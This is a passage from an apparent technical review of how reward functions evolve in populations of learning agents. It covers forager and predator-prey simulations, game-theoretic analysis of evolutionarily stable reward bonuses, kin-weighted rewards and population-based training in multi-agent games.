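The forager may then die, with a probability that depends on its energy and its age, t. One part of this probability falls as energy rises and the other grows exponentially with age. The 2024 paper prints the energy part as 0.01 / [1 + 0.02 exp(0.2e)]. That cannot be what the program used. The founders start with 20 units of energy, and the formula would give them a 0.5% chance of dying at each step, or about 200 steps to live. The 2025 paper has the same constants in a different arrangement, and using it here gives

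chance of death = 0.01 × [1 − 1 / (1 + 0.02 exp(−0.2e))] + 0.0000002 × exp(0.000004t).

The energy part is now about 4 in a million with 20 units and about 200 in a million with no energy, which fits the lifetimes in the paper far better.

The forager may also have a child. The 2024 paper prints the chance of this as

b(e) = 0.0004 / [1 + exp(0.1e)],

which falls as energy rises, so that starving foragers would breed the most. The text says the opposite, and a minus sign has almost certainly gone missing in front of 0.1e. The birth formula in the 2025 paper has the minus sign and rises with energy. (That paper has its own slip. Its constants put the halfway point of the birth rate at 100 units of energy for prey and 1,000 for predators, while its text gives 20 to 30 and 240 to 260. Changing one constant from 0.1 to 0.4 would bring both into line.)

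With the minus sign restored, a forager with 20 units of energy has a child about once every 2,800 steps, and one with no energy about once every 5,000. Hunger thus cuts the birth rate by less than half, but it multiplies the energy part of the death rate by more than 50. Food therefore helps a forager reproduce mainly by keeping it alive.

For each birth, the simulation tries ten random places near the parent, and the birth fails if all ten are occupied. The child takes 40% of the parent's energy. A parent with 20 units passes on 8, which last about 4,000 steps at a typical rate of use.

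The random changes to the child's two reward weights come from a Cauchy distribution, which looks like a bell curve but has much heavier tails. Half of the changes are smaller than 0.02, but about one in 79 is larger than 1. These occasional large changes let a lineage skip intermediate values that do badly, which small changes alone could not do. The simulation keeps every weight between −10 and 10.

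### The rewards that evolved

Each run began with 50 foragers whose weights were close to zero. It lasted about ten million steps, or 300 to 400 generations. Kanagawa and Doya did five runs in the standard field and looked at the last 5,000 foragers in each.

Nearly all of these foragers had a positive weight for food, and for most it was above 4, even though the simulation didn't specify that food should be rewarding. The weight for motor action was slightly negative in three runs, as one would expect if it discourages wasted effort. In the other two it was strongly positive, so those foragers were rewarded for exerting themselves.

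The reward for exertion can easily outweigh the reward for food. Suppose both weights are 5 and a forager eats just enough to replace 0.003 units of energy per step. Food then brings it an average reward of 0.015 per step. Pushing at full force brings 0.05 per step if the force is scaled to a maximum of 1, and far more if it is not. Such a forager would learn mainly to keep moving and would eat whatever it ran into.

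Kanagawa and Doya guess that this reward helps young foragers by giving them a reason to move before they have ever found food. The guess is plausible because foragers have little time to learn. A forager updates its policy once every 1,024 steps and lives for 6,310 steps on average, so it typically gets only about six updates. A learner with so little time may do better with a reward it can collect at once, like the agents in Sorg's Fish-or-Bait world that did best when they settled for worms. Kanagawa and Doya add that the same reward could handicap an adult that already knows how to forage. Their guess doesn't address whether selection or chance produced the split between runs.

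They then varied how easy food was to find. Three fields had the same food supply but different areas. In two more, food appeared in a cluster, which stayed at the center of one field and moved from corner to corner of the other after every 1,000 meals.

| Field | Average lifetime (steps) | Food eaten per step | Food weight | Action weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 120,668 | 0.0045 | Slightly positive | No clear trend |
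| Standard | 6,310 | 0.0010 | Strongly positive | Strongly positive or slightly negative |
| Large | 5,718 | 0.0008 | Strongly positive | As in standard, a little lower |
| Food at center | 74,318 | 0.0039 | Almost no change | Almost no change |
| Moving food | 6,794 | 0.00096 | Strongly positive | Mostly negative |

The weights hardly evolved where food was plentiful. Kanagawa and Doya attribute this to almost any forager being able to survive there, so that a good reward function gives little advantage. They suspect that in the field with food at the center, where a forager was born mattered more than its reward function.

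Long lives also slow evolution by reducing the number of births. The number of births in a run is roughly the number of foragers alive, times the length of the run, divided by the average lifetime. The standard field had about 230,000 births. The small field could hold at most 200 foragers, so it had at most 17,000. Mutations happen only at birth, so a lineage with few births stays close to its starting weights whether selection is weak or strong. Running the small field until it had as many births as the standard field would help separate the two explanations.

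The moving-food condition is a cleaner comparison because its foragers lived about as long and ate about as much as those on the standard field. Their action weights were mostly negative in all five runs. Kanagawa and Doya reason that a forager moving at random finds evenly spread food fairly often but tends to miss a moving cluster, so learning matters more and favors rewards that save energy.

The last experiments added a second kind of food, either poor or poisonous. Poor food gave 0.2 units of energy, compared with 1 for normal food. Its reward weight ranged from negative to positive, although eating it always helped a little. A dislike of poor food might keep foragers searching for normal food. Poisonous food took energy away (the paper gives both 0.4 and 0.6 units), but its weight was positive in most runs. The weight for normal food was always strongly positive. Kanagawa and Doya conclude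 that one dominant reward evolves reliably while less important rewards diverge, and they compare these less important rewards to personal preferences.

### Predators, fear and company

In 2025 Kanagawa and Doya put predators on the field. A predator is 1.4 times as wide as its prey and eats by touching a prey animal with its mouth, which gives it 60% of the victim's energy. Each run started with 150 prey and 10 predators, and the simulation allowed at most 450 and 50. Both species learn, and both inherit four weights:

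reward = w_eat × (items eaten) + 0.01 × w_act × (force used) + 0.1 × w_prey × (closeness of nearest prey) + 0.1 × w_pred × (closeness of nearest predator).

Closeness is 0 when the sensors detect nothing and 1 at contact. For a prey animal, a negative w_pred acts as fear and a positive w_prey as a liking for company.

A prey animal cannot learn from being caught by a predator, because it dies. Fear, a penalty for being close to a predator, comes earlier, while the animal can still learn to turn away. The animal's sensors cover only an arc in front of it, so turning its back on the predator also ends the penalty.

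In five runs of about ten million steps each, the prey went through roughly 500 generations and the predators roughly 50. Both species evolved a positive weight for eating. In three runs, most prey evolved fear. In the other two, most had a positive weight for predators and a strong liking for other prey. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that living in groups had replaced individual escape as a defense. One of the three runs in which most prey evolved fear supports this. After about five million steps, its prey split into a lineage that liked company and formed larger groups, and another that kept more to itself and turned away from predators more sharply. The second lineage became the more numerous between eight and nine million steps.

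The rewards that prey evolved depended on how easily predators could hunt them. When Kanagawa and Doya widened the predators' mouths, which made hunting easier, the average number of prey fell from 398 with the smallest mouths to 331 with the largest. The prey evolved stronger fear and a stronger liking for one another, while their reward weight for food fell.

The effect of food is harder to explain. As the food supply increased, the average number of predators rose from 18.5 to 25.4, while the number of prey fell slightly. Prey became more solitary when food was scarce, perhaps because companions compete for it. Fear was about equally common at the low and middle levels of supply, and Kanagawa and Doya suggest that the low level had too few predators to favor more of it. By that reasoning, the highest level should have produced the most fear because it had the most predators, but most prey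 there had a positive weight for predators.

To find out whether any danger would produce fear, Kanagawa and Doya replaced the predators with pitfalls that never moved and took 10 units of energy from an agent at each collision. The reward weight for being near a pitfall was positive in all five runs. Food had piled up around the pitfalls, so going near them was risky but often worth it, and some agents survived three or four collisions. Kanagawa and Doya conclude that predators that actively hunt play an important part in the evolution of fear. The experiment does not isolate which feature of predators matters, because the pitfalls were also less deadly, never multiplied and had food around them. It does show that an evolved reward can be a misleading guide to what is good for an agent. These agents were rewarded for being near pitfalls, which could only hurt them, because pitfalls were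 a sign of food.

### The fitness function in the rules

Kanagawa and Doya call their method more natural than central selection because how well an inherited trait does depends on the population. But they also chose the formulas for birth and death, and together these determine how many children a forager can expect:

expected children = 𝔼 Σ_t b(e_t) × Π_{k<t} [1 − h(k, e_k)].

Here e_t is the forager's energy at age t, and h is its chance of dying at each step. The product is the chance that it is still alive at age t. The formula leaves out births that fail for lack of space. The rules determine the formula's value, although no program calculates it. It is an *implicit fitness function*, and it plays much the same role as F in the optimal reward problem.

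In these formulas, energy is the only thing a forager can change that affects its chances of surviving and breeding, and food is the only source of energy. These rules made a liking for food very likely to spread, even though the experimenters did not specify that food is good, so the main result is less surprising than it first appears. The reward for exertion and the attraction to pitfalls are more informative because the rules did not make them obvious.

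The experimenters also had to adjust the rules until the population could survive. In tests of about a million steps, none of ten populations died out with the final energy settings. Nine of ten died out when the experimenters doubled the energy needed to stay alive, and all ten did when they doubled the energy needed to move. Central selection avoids this problem because the program fills the next generation however badly the last one did.

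Extinction also affects which results get reported. For the richest field in the 2025 study, Kanagawa and Doya used only 5 of 13 runs because extinction was common. With the largest mouths, they excluded one run in which the predators died out soon after the prey population crashed. Those predators had a strong liking for food and for the sight of prey. In the remaining runs, predators with large mouths tended to have a negative weight for eating, which Kanagawa and Doya interpret as restraint that keeps hunting sustainable. However, a predator that holds back leaves more prey for its greedier neighbors, so selection within a run may not favor restraint. Greedy populations may instead be missing from the results because they were more likely to die out.

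With birth and death, several things that a central scorer has to decide become outcomes of the simulation. Singh and colleagues fixed the length of a life in advance, whereas a forager on Kanagawa and Doya's field lives longer if its reward function leads it to learn to feed itself. The timing of births also matters, as does crowding, which could favor rewards that lead foragers away from one another even if they eat no better. Most importantly, because the foragers share their food, the energy in the formula depends on how much the others eat.

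## How other learning agents change which rewards are selected

Kanagawa and Doya's foragers share their food, so selection on their rewards is *frequency-dependent*, meaning a trait's success depends on which traits the rest of the population carries.

The optimal reward problem leaves out the effect of other agents, because it gives each reward function r a single average fitness, J(r). In a population, fitness becomes J(r, q), where q is the other agents' reward function. The r with the highest fitness against q tends to spread, but as it spreads it changes q, and a different r may then have the highest fitness.

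The process can stop at an *evolutionarily stable* reward function, which no rare alternative can displace once it is common. It is enough that

J(q, q) > J(r, q) for every other r,

so that an agent surrounded by carriers of q does best by carrying q too. This condition compares a mutant with its neighbors. It does not compare a whole population of q with a whole population of something else, and those two comparisons can have opposite results.

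### Two agents and a bonus

Suppose two agents take amounts x and y from a shared resource, and each unit is worth less the more they take in total. The first agent's fitness is x(1 − x − y) and the second's is y(1 − x − y). The first agent learns from its fitness plus a bonus, b, for every unit it takes:

reward = x(1 − x − y) + bx = x(1 + b − x − y).

With b = 0 this is the fitness-based reward. A positive bonus rewards taking for its own sake, and a negative one discourages it.

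For any fixed y, the reward is highest at x = (1 + b − y)/2, which is the agent's *best response* to y. If the second agent has a bonus of c, its best response to x is y = (1 + c − x)/2. When both keep learning, they settle where both equations hold:

x = (1 + 2b − c)/3 and y = (1 + 2c − b)/3.

This is a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of choices from which neither agent can gain reward by changing only its own. The value of each unit, 1 − x − y, is then (1 − b − c)/3, so the first agent's fitness is

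F(b, c) = (1 + 2b − c)(1 − b − c)/9.

With no bonuses, each agent takes 1/3 and has a fitness of 1/9, or 0.111.

A designer who had to give both agents the same bonus would maximize F(b, b) = (1 + b)(1 − 2b)/9. Its slope, (−1 − 4b)/9, is zero at b = −0.25. Each agent then takes only 0.25 and has a fitness of 0.125, the most that two equal agents can each get.

Selection between individuals works differently, because a mutation changes b and leaves the partner's c alone. The slope of F(b, c) in b is (1 − 4b − c)/9, so the best bonus against c is

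b = (1 − c)/4.

Against partners with no bonus, the best bonus is 0.25. The agent with this bonus takes 0.5, its partner cuts back to taking 0.25, and their fitnesses are 0.125 and 0.0625, respectively. If that bonus becomes common, the best reply is a bonus of 0.1875, and the best reply to that is about 0.203. Successive best replies converge on 0.2, which is the best reply to itself. A bonus of 0.2 is therefore evolutionarily stable, but if every agent has it, each takes 0.4 and has a fitness of only 0.080.

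The table gives the first agent's fitness for three possible bonuses on each side.

| First agent's bonus | Partner has −0.25 | Partner has 0 | Partner has +0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 0.125 | 0.069 | 0.035 |
| 0 | 0.174 | 0.111 | 0.071 |
| +0.2 | 0.193 | 0.124 | 0.080 |

The bottom row is best in every column, although both agents would be better off in the top left corner. Among agents with a +0.2 bonus, an agent with no bonus gets 0.071, while the others get 0.080 from each other, so the fitness-based reward cannot return once it is gone.

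For a lone agent, the optimal reward function can never do worse than the fitness-based one, but here selection replaces the fitness-based reward with one that leaves everyone worse off. Unlike the bird looking for worms, these learners have enough time, memory and planning depth to find the exact best response to their partners, so the bonus helps its carrier only because of what it leads the partner to do.

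### The partner has to respond

The partner doesn't need to know about the bonus. Suppose an agent without a bonus meets a carrier of +0.2 that is used to taking 0.4. The newcomer learns to take 0.3, its best response. Each unit is then worth more to the carrier than before, so it learns to take 0.45. The newcomer drops to 0.275, the carrier rises to 0.4625, and the two amounts approach 0.267 and 0.467. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *The dynamic evolution of preferences*, point out that simple adjustment of this kind reaches the equilibrium in a wide class of games even if neither player can see what the other wants.

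But the two agents need time together. If they meet once and part, each can learn only how the population behaves on average, and a rare mutant has almost no effect on that average. In a population with no bonuses, the partner's amount then stays at 1/3. A mutant with bonus b learns to take 1/3 + b/2, and its fitness is

(1/3 + b/2)(1/3 − b/2) = 1/9 − b²/4.

Any bonus, positive or negative, lowers this, so a bonus of zero is now stable. Where a bonus of +0.2 is common, a mutant without a bonus gets 0.090, compared with 0.080 for the residents, and spreads. The same mutation succeeds or fails depending on whether partners stay together long enough to adjust to each other.

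Actual learners may not reach best responses. *Evolutionary Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Group Social Dilemmas* (Mintz and Fu, 2024) simulated five Q-learners that could each pay 1 to contribute to a common project. In one version, each contribution returned only 0.9 to the contributor, so a perfect learner would stop contributing. With a high learning rate and a low discount factor, the agents still contributed about 85% of the time. Mintz and Fu also let agents die and reproduce, but the agents inherited how much they explored, not what they found rewarding. Depending on the game, selection raised exploration, lowered it or held it at an intermediate level. If both traits were inherited, a population might therefore change its behavior without changing its rewards.

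### Preference evolution in economics

Economists have studied this problem since Güth and Yaari (1992) introduced what became known as the indirect evolutionary approach. In this approach, people inherit preferences rather than actions, and the material results of acting on those preferences determine which preferences spread. Preferences correspond to the reward function, and material results correspond to fitness. However, economists usually assume that people play an equilibrium and don't model how they learn to play it.

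The two-agent example is a case of a model by Heifetz and colleagues. In their version, the first agent's fitness is x(1 − x − sy), where s measures how strongly the partner's action affects it, and the stable bonus is

s² / (4 + 2s − s²).

They assume that s lies between −1 and 1, and the formula gives the 0.2 derived above when s is 1. When s is zero, the agents do not affect each other and the stable bonus is zero. The bonus is positive for every other s, including negative values, where each agent benefits from what the other does. At s = −0.5, for example, the stable bonus is about 0.09, and it raises everyone's fitness from 0.444 to 0.463. A designer could raise fitness further, to 0.5, by setting the bonus to 0.5. So selection on individuals does not always make a population worse off, but it does not find the bonus that would be best for all in either example.

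Heifetz and colleagues also prove that all the agents end up with the stable bonus if the population starts with some agents at every level of bonus and fitter agents always increase relative to less fit ones. They interpret the bonus as overconfidence, since an agent that overrates the return on its own actions by 0.2 behaves exactly like one that gets an extra reward of 0.2 per unit. We therefore cannot tell from behavior in this game whether selection has changed what an agent likes or what it believes.

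*What to maximize if you must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) shows that in almost every game with a continuous range of actions, and for almost every way of distorting a player's goals, some amount of distortion benefits the player. The result therefore does not depend on a convenient choice of game. A small bonus moves the agent's action slightly away from its best response, which barely lowers its fitness because fitness is nearly flat around that point. The partner's reaction, however, changes the agent's fitness in proportion to the bonus. In a population without bonuses, a bonus of 0.01 lowers its carrier's fitness by 0.000025 if the partner cannot react and raises it by about 0.0011 if the partner can. The same reasoning explains why an employer can benefit from hiring a negotiator whose goals differ slightly from the employer's own.

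The theorem covers equilibria in which players can adjust their actions slightly in either direction. With only a few possible actions, a small bonus may not change anyone's choice. But *Learning, exploitation and bias in games* finds a similar effect with two actions, one more selfish than the other. Agents that learn from true fitness reach an equilibrium in which those taking the selfish action do better. This favors a bias toward that action, and evolutionarily stable rewards can differ considerably from true fitness.

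Leimar and McNamara (2019), in *Learning leads to bounded rationality and the evolution of cognitive bias*, found the same kind of distortion in groups whose members learn how much to invest in a joint project. A tendency to overestimate the cost of investing can evolve, because the others partly make up for a member that invests less. Leimar and McNamara describe their learners as boundedly rational, since learning follows the immediate reward and does not account for how others will respond in later rounds. By that standard, the two agents above are limited too. An agent that had no bonus but foresaw its partner's adjustment would take 0.5 straight away. Foresight is not a simple solution, though, because if both agents did this, they would use up all the value of the resource and get nothing.

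#### What others can observe

Critics of this literature question why agents would be able to observe each other's preferences. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, showed that this assumption changes which outcomes can be stable. If agents cannot observe preferences, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the fitness game, which in the example means that each agent takes 1/3. If they can, it must be efficient, which would mean each takes 0.25.

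The apparent conflict with the stable bonus of +0.2 arises because Dekel and colleagues allow every possible preference, while the example allows only bonuses proportional to the amount taken. A mutant that is indifferent between all outcomes could take 0.4 when it meets a carrier of +0.2, and do as well as the carrier, but take 0.25 when it meets another mutant of its own kind, and do better. Such mutants would spread. A reward function can therefore be stable against every alternative an experimenter lists but unstable against one left off the list. This mutant is not very convincing as a learning agent, because indifference means a constant reward, which cannot guide the agent to take 0.4 in one case and 0.25 in the other. A reward that depended on recognizing the partner might produce that behavior.

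Most real cases lie between perfect observation and none. In *What to maximize if you must*, players see each other's bonus with a random error of limited size, and the population still does not settle on a bonus of zero. Dekel and colleagues found that even rare observation of a partner's exact preferences can destabilize an otherwise stable equilibrium. Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, replies that if each observation carries almost no information, every *strict* Nash equilibrium (one in which a player who changes its action alone always loses) remains stable, however often players observe each other.

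### Partners that share a reward

The cases so far assume that a rare mutant almost always meets a partner without the mutation. But relatives often interact, and then a mutant's partner may well carry the same reward function. Let σ be the probability that it does. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, analyzed this case for preferences that partners cannot observe. The stable preference gives weight 1 − σ to the agent's own fitness and weight σ to the fitness it would have if its partner acted the same way. They call an agent with this preference *Homo moralis* because it judges an action partly by what would happen if everyone did the same.

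In the two-agent example, this agent maximizes

(1 − σ) x(1 − x − y) + σ x(1 − 2x),

and a pair of such agents settles at x = 1/(3 + σ). A bonus of −σ/(3 + σ) leads to the same amount, so that is the stable bonus when partners cannot respond to an individual's reward.

When partners do adjust to each other, a mutant's average fitness is (1 − σ)F(b, c) + σF(b, b). Setting its slope to zero at b = c gives a stable bonus of

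(1 − 2σ)/(5 − σ).

The table compares the two cases, with the resulting fitness in parentheses.

| Chance that a mutant's partner shares its reward | Partners cannot respond | Partners adjust to each other |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (random pairs) | 0 (0.111) | +0.20 (0.080) |
| 1/2 (as with full siblings) | −0.14 (0.122) | 0 (0.111) |
| 1 (always the same) | −0.25 (0.125) | −0.25 (0.125) |

Two opposing pressures act on the bonus. The partner's response favors taking more, and shared rewards favor restraint. Between siblings that adjust to each other, these pressures happen to cancel, so the stable reward is the fitness-based one. Agents can therefore influence each other even in a population with fitness-based rewards. In the bottom row, selection on individuals leads to the same bonus a designer would choose for the whole population, because a mutant never meets anyone it could exploit.

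### Selecting a reward for what the group earns

Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, tested these ideas with neural networks in two five-player video games. In Cleanup, apples grow in a field only while the players keep a separate body of water clean. Players get a reward of 1 for each apple and nothing for cleaning, so each would rather pick apples while someone else cleans. No apples grow at the start, so someone has to clean before anyone can eat. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and never grow back where the players have picked them all. Players can also fine each other, which subtracts 1 from the reward of the player who fines and 50 from the reward of the player who is fined.

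Each agent received its own reward for apples and fines plus an intrinsic reward:

total reward = own reward + u(recent rewards of all five players).

The function u was a neural network with only two hidden units. Its inputs were running totals of reward that shrank by 2.5% per step, so a reward's contribution halved after about 27 steps. Depending on its weights, the network could make another player's success pleasant, unpleasant or irrelevant.

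A population of 50 agents played 1,000-step games in randomly drawn groups of five. In some conditions, each agent had its own reward network, and selection favored networks whose agents earned more for themselves. In the main condition, the reward networks formed a separate population. The program drew one reward network for each game, gave it to all five players, and scored it by the group's total earnings. Selection of the policy networks, which chose the actions, still depended on individual earnings.

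Wang and colleagues also tried sorting the players, so that cooperative agents played with other cooperative agents.

| Reward network | Groups | Total earnings in Cleanup | Total earnings in Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random | 0 | 400 |
| None | Sorted | Same as random | Same as random |
| One per agent | Random | No better than none | Moderately better than none |
| One per agent | Sorted | Very high | Very high |
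| Shared by the group | Random | As high as sorted | As high as sorted |

The 400 in Harvest is what a group collects when everyone picks apples as fast as possible and the field runs out. The shared networks also did as well as an earlier hand-written reward that penalized inequality between players.

The second row helps explain the fourth. Sorting alone did not help, and neither did an individual reward network in Cleanup, but combining the two did. Agents needed a reward that could take others into account, and selection favored a generous version only when generous agents met each other.

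Sorting depends on a reliable measure of cooperativeness, which the program took directly from its records. In Cleanup, it counted how often each agent had cleaned. In Harvest, it ranked agents by how far their earnings fell below the group's average, so an agent that simply foraged badly would look cooperative.

Wang and colleagues present the shared network as a form of group selection, but it also fits the bottom row of the table for two agents. All five players carry the same reward network, so they never play against carriers of a different one. The group's total is five times its carriers' average earnings, so scoring the network by that average would give the same ranking. Who plays with whom changes the outcome, rather than the group score. The study did not test whether group scoring can achieve the same result without sharing, which would require putting different reward networks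 in one group and scoring them on the group's total.

The best networks differed between the games. In Cleanup, one of the two hidden units had almost no influence, and the network in effect simply rewarded agents for other players' success. In Harvest, both units had large weights of opposite sign. Wang and colleagues suggest that this more complex function kept agents from being rewarded for others' success when it came from picking too many apples. A variant that used players' expected rewards as inputs, instead of their recent ones, worked less well and was less stable, probably because agents predict rewards poorly until they have learned a good deal.

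Three features of the study limit what we can conclude from it about evolved rewards. Agents knew one another's earnings exactly. New agents inherited what earlier policy networks had learned, so the reward functions did not have to support learning from scratch, as they must for Kanagawa and Doya's foragers. The error bands in the published graphs show variation between agents in a population, not between independent runs, so they do not indicate how reliably evolution would arrive at the same rewards.

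### Writing relatedness into the reward

If selection under shared ancestry favors concern for relatives, an experimenter could skip the evolution and write that concern into the reward. In *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, Abrantes and colleagues do this by rewarding each agent at every step for the genes it shares with everyone alive:

reward = Σ_j k(i, j).

Here k(i, j) is the fraction of agent i's genes that agent j also carries. An agent counts itself as 1, so with two living offspring that each share half its genes, it gets a reward of 2 per step. When it dies, it receives a final reward that sums the future copies of its genes, with later copies discounted. The learning algorithm estimates this sum from how well the surviving relatives are expected to do.

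This is a fitness-based reward in a broad sense, with fitness counted in genes rather than offspring. The reward does not evolve, and Abrantes and colleagues note that agents receive it from outside, which is possible only in a simulation. They also note that it is always aligned with fitness but may not be the best reward for a given learner.

The experiment used a grid world where agents gather food, attack one another and reproduce when they have stored enough. In the simpler version, five families each have one gene, so two agents are either genetically identical or unrelated. The agents first learned to survive and to attack everyone they met. They became better at finding food, began to reproduce, and then killed many of their own relatives, whom they now met more often. Next they learned to spare their relatives. Finally, old agents that could no longer reproduce let younger relatives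 kill and eat them, which passed on their stored food. The population grew, while the average lifespan fell.

These agents could see which others were their relatives, but they had to learn to act on this. Abrantes and colleagues also trained families with CMA-ES, an evolutionary search method that adjusted the policies directly. When they put the two best families from each method into one world, those trained with the relatedness reward consistently drove the others to extinction. The comparison somewhat favors the relatedness reward because, as they point out, CMA-ES was not designed for settings where the other agents keep changing.

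In the harder version, agents had 32 genes and two parents, so kinship could take any of 33 values. Agents learned to keep the founders' genes in the population more successfully, apparently by gathering in one part of the map to find mates. In *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025) are not convinced that this result shows social behavior beyond what fixed teams would produce.

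Their own reward adds up what everyone earns, weighted by genetic similarity, h:

reward_i = r_i + Σ_{j≠i} h(i, j) r_j.

They tested it in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which cooperating costs a player C and gives the other player a larger benefit, B. A selfish player never cooperates. With the new reward, cooperating changes a player's reward by hB − C, so it pays whenever

hB > C.

This has the form of *Hamilton's rule*, which biologists use to predict when a gene for helping relatives will spread. Rosseau and colleagues gave each of 64 Q-learners a different combination of six two-valued genes, covering every possible combination, and let each learn separately how to treat each of the others. The agents learned to cooperate with those whose similarity to them was above the threshold the rule predicts, and to defect against those below it. With ordinary rewards, they always defected.

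In another experiment, agents could not tell their partners apart, so they had to treat them all alike. The agents were divided into eight communities of eight identical agents, with some links between communities. Cooperation was more common when there were fewer links between communities and when the benefit of cooperating was large relative to what the cooperator gave up.

The condition hB > C follows from the reward by arithmetic, so the agreement with Hamilton's rule confirms that the learners work but is not evidence that such rewards would evolve. The two rules also use different measures of relatedness. In Hamilton's theory, relatedness is similarity beyond what two random members of the population share. Among the 64 agents, a random pair already has half its genes in common, so h is 0.5 between strangers, and an agent would help a stranger whenever B is more than twice C. Helping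 random strangers benefits carriers of every gene variant equally, so the helper's variants gain no advantage to offset the cost, and selection would remove a reward that encouraged such help.

Rosseau and colleagues plan to move to Neural MMO, a video game world with limited food and water, where agents would reproduce and their genes would mutate. They propose three rewards, based on how long an agent's genes survive, how many copies they gain, or both. They expect, but have not yet observed, an arms race of increasingly complex strategies and agents that get along with two groups that are hostile to each other. An earlier abstract, *Toward Evolutionary Autocurricula*, listed an open-ended world as future work.

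### What each level of selection assumes

Selection on individuals in random groups requires the fewest assumptions, only births and deaths, but it does not prevent rewards that harm everyone from spreading. The more cooperative results all depend on some way of keeping carriers of similar rewards together or distinguishing them from other agents.

Sorting by cooperativeness requires a signal that selfish agents cannot fake. Biologists call a gene a *greenbeard* if it gives its carriers a visible mark and makes them help others with the mark. A mutant that has the mark but doesn't help can exploit them. Wang and colleagues suggest adding deception in later work.

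A shared reward network requires a mechanism that gives a whole group the same reward function and copies it according to how well the group does. Wang and colleagues suggest that a cultural norm might work this way, spreading between groups regardless of which individuals prosper. Bacteria offer another parallel, because they can acquire DNA from one another and so share a trait without sharing a parent. In an ordinary animal population, however, each individual inherits its own reward function, so a selfish mutant can appear inside a generous group.

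Rewards based on relatedness depend on agents knowing who their relatives are, or at least mostly meeting relatives. Agents can end up among relatives without this being designed. On Kanagawa and Doya's field, children start life near their parent, so a forager's neighbors are more likely than foragers elsewhere to have similar reward weights. That could favor restraint. But neighbors also compete for food and free space, so leaving food for one relative may only help it crowd out another. Whether restraint is favored depends on how quickly the young move away, which Kanagawa and Doya did not set out to vary.

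## Populations that hold different rewards at once

The searches for Hungry-Thirsty and Boxes each returned one winning reward function. Evolution toward a stable reward also ends with one, because every member of the population eventually carries it. But a population can keep several reward functions at once, which can help when its members have different jobs or when nobody knows in advance which behavior will be useful.

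### Two rewards for one team

Liu, Singh and colleagues (2012), in *Optimal Rewards in Multiagent Teams*, extended the optimal reward problem to teams. All the agents share one measure of fitness, but each has its own reward function. The optimal rewards are the set

(r\*_1, …, r\*_n) = arg max 𝔼_{h∼⟨A_1(r_1), …, A_n(r_n), E⟩} [F(h)],

where h records what all the agents observed and did, and F is the team's average score per step. As with a lone agent, the optimum cannot do worse than the fitness-based reward. Agents also cannot gain at each other's expense, because they all get the same score. But a reward function in the set has no fitness of its own. A reward that keeps one agent at home is useful only if another agent goes out.

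The first test world, Food-Shelter, is a seven-by-five grid with a shelter at the bottom and five walled corridors at the top. Food appears at the end of one corridor, and when an agent gathers it, the team gets 1 point and new food appears in another corridor. The shelter breaks with probability 0.3 per step, and the team then loses 1 point per step until an agent repairs it. If both agents leave it for ten steps, they lose about seven points on average, so one should stay while the other fetches food. In the other world, Pursuit, both agents have the same job of chasing prey that runs from whichever agent is closer. They can catch it only by pinning it in a corner.

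The agents plan by simulating possible futures up to eight steps ahead. They know how the world works but have to predict each other from past behavior. Agent i's reward is

r_i = (team's points) + θ_i (1 − 1/c),

where the second term is like the worm-hunting bird's reward for actions it had not taken lately, except that c counts the steps since the agent was last on its current square. A negative θ_i turns this reward into a penalty.

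Liu and colleagues compared three teams. The fitness-based team kept θ at zero for both agents. In the separate-reward team, each agent adjusted its own θ with the gradient method that Sorg and colleagues had used for the bird. The shared-reward team used the same method but had to use a single θ for both agents.

With the same computing time per decision, both teams that learned their rewards beat the fitness-based team in both worlds. In Food-Shelter, the separate-reward team did slightly better than the shared-reward team. In most of its 100 runs at the greatest planning depth, one agent ended with a θ near zero and the other with a positive θ, and runs without this split scored lower. In Pursuit, the separate-reward team's two agents usually learned about the same θ, and the shared-reward team did better. Sharing probably helped there because each agent's reward could also improve from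 the other's experience.

Liu and colleagues also measured how far the agents in Food-Shelter divided the work, on a scale from 0 (both do the same mix of jobs) to 1 (one only gathers and the other only repairs). The separate-reward team divided it far more than the fitness-based team did, except at the greatest planning depths, where the fitness-based team matched or exceeded it. Liu and colleagues did not report this measure for the shared-reward team, so the main evidence that separate rewards divide roles better than one shared reward is the small difference in scores. Agents with a shared reward can still behave differently, since each can see where the other is and plan around it.

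Two agents that learn together for a whole lifetime can learn to divide roles between them, but in a population with inherited rewards, partners may meet at random. Suppose a pair scores 1 if one agent explores and the other stays home, and 0 otherwise. If a fraction x of the population inherits the exploring reward, explorers score 1 − x on average and agents that stay home score x. The rarer type scores higher, so selection holds the population at half of each. Both rewards persist even though diversity itself is not selected for, but half of the pairs match two agents of the same type, so the average score is only 0.5. A single reward function that favored exploring only while the partner was at home could score higher and replace the mixture.

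### Thirty players with their own rewards

In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018), Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues trained 30 agents to play Capture the Flag. In this video game, two teams try to carry each other's flag back to their own base as often as they can in five minutes. An agent's fitness was its chance of winning. Agents rewarded only for winning learned nothing, because each match gives a player one result for 4,500 actions.

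Each agent had its own reward function, a table of weights for 13 events such as picking up the flag, tagging an opponent or having its own flag captured. The weights started at random sizes, but the experimenters chose their signs. From time to time, the program compared two agents. If one was much more likely to win, the other copied its policy, reward weights and learning settings. Each copied value then had a 5% chance of changing by 20% in either direction. About half of all copies therefore had no new mutation in their reward weights, and a weight needed four 20% increases to double.

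Early in training, the agents had a large reward for picking up the opponents' flag. This reward later fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for losing a flag doubled. The agents also began to defend their base more.

*Capture the Flag* (2019), DeepMind's summary of the work, reports that these agents reached a skill rating of nearly 1,600, well above strong human players, while agents with a fixed reward stayed below them. But the fixed-reward agents also trained only against copies of themselves and had a simpler memory, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of evolving the reward.

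A test without opponents comes closer. Pairs of agents collected flags on unfamiliar maps. Agents trained in a population with the game's standard points as their reward collected 14 flags per match, while agents with evolved rewards but otherwise the same design collected 23. Adding a memory that works at two speeds raised this to 37.

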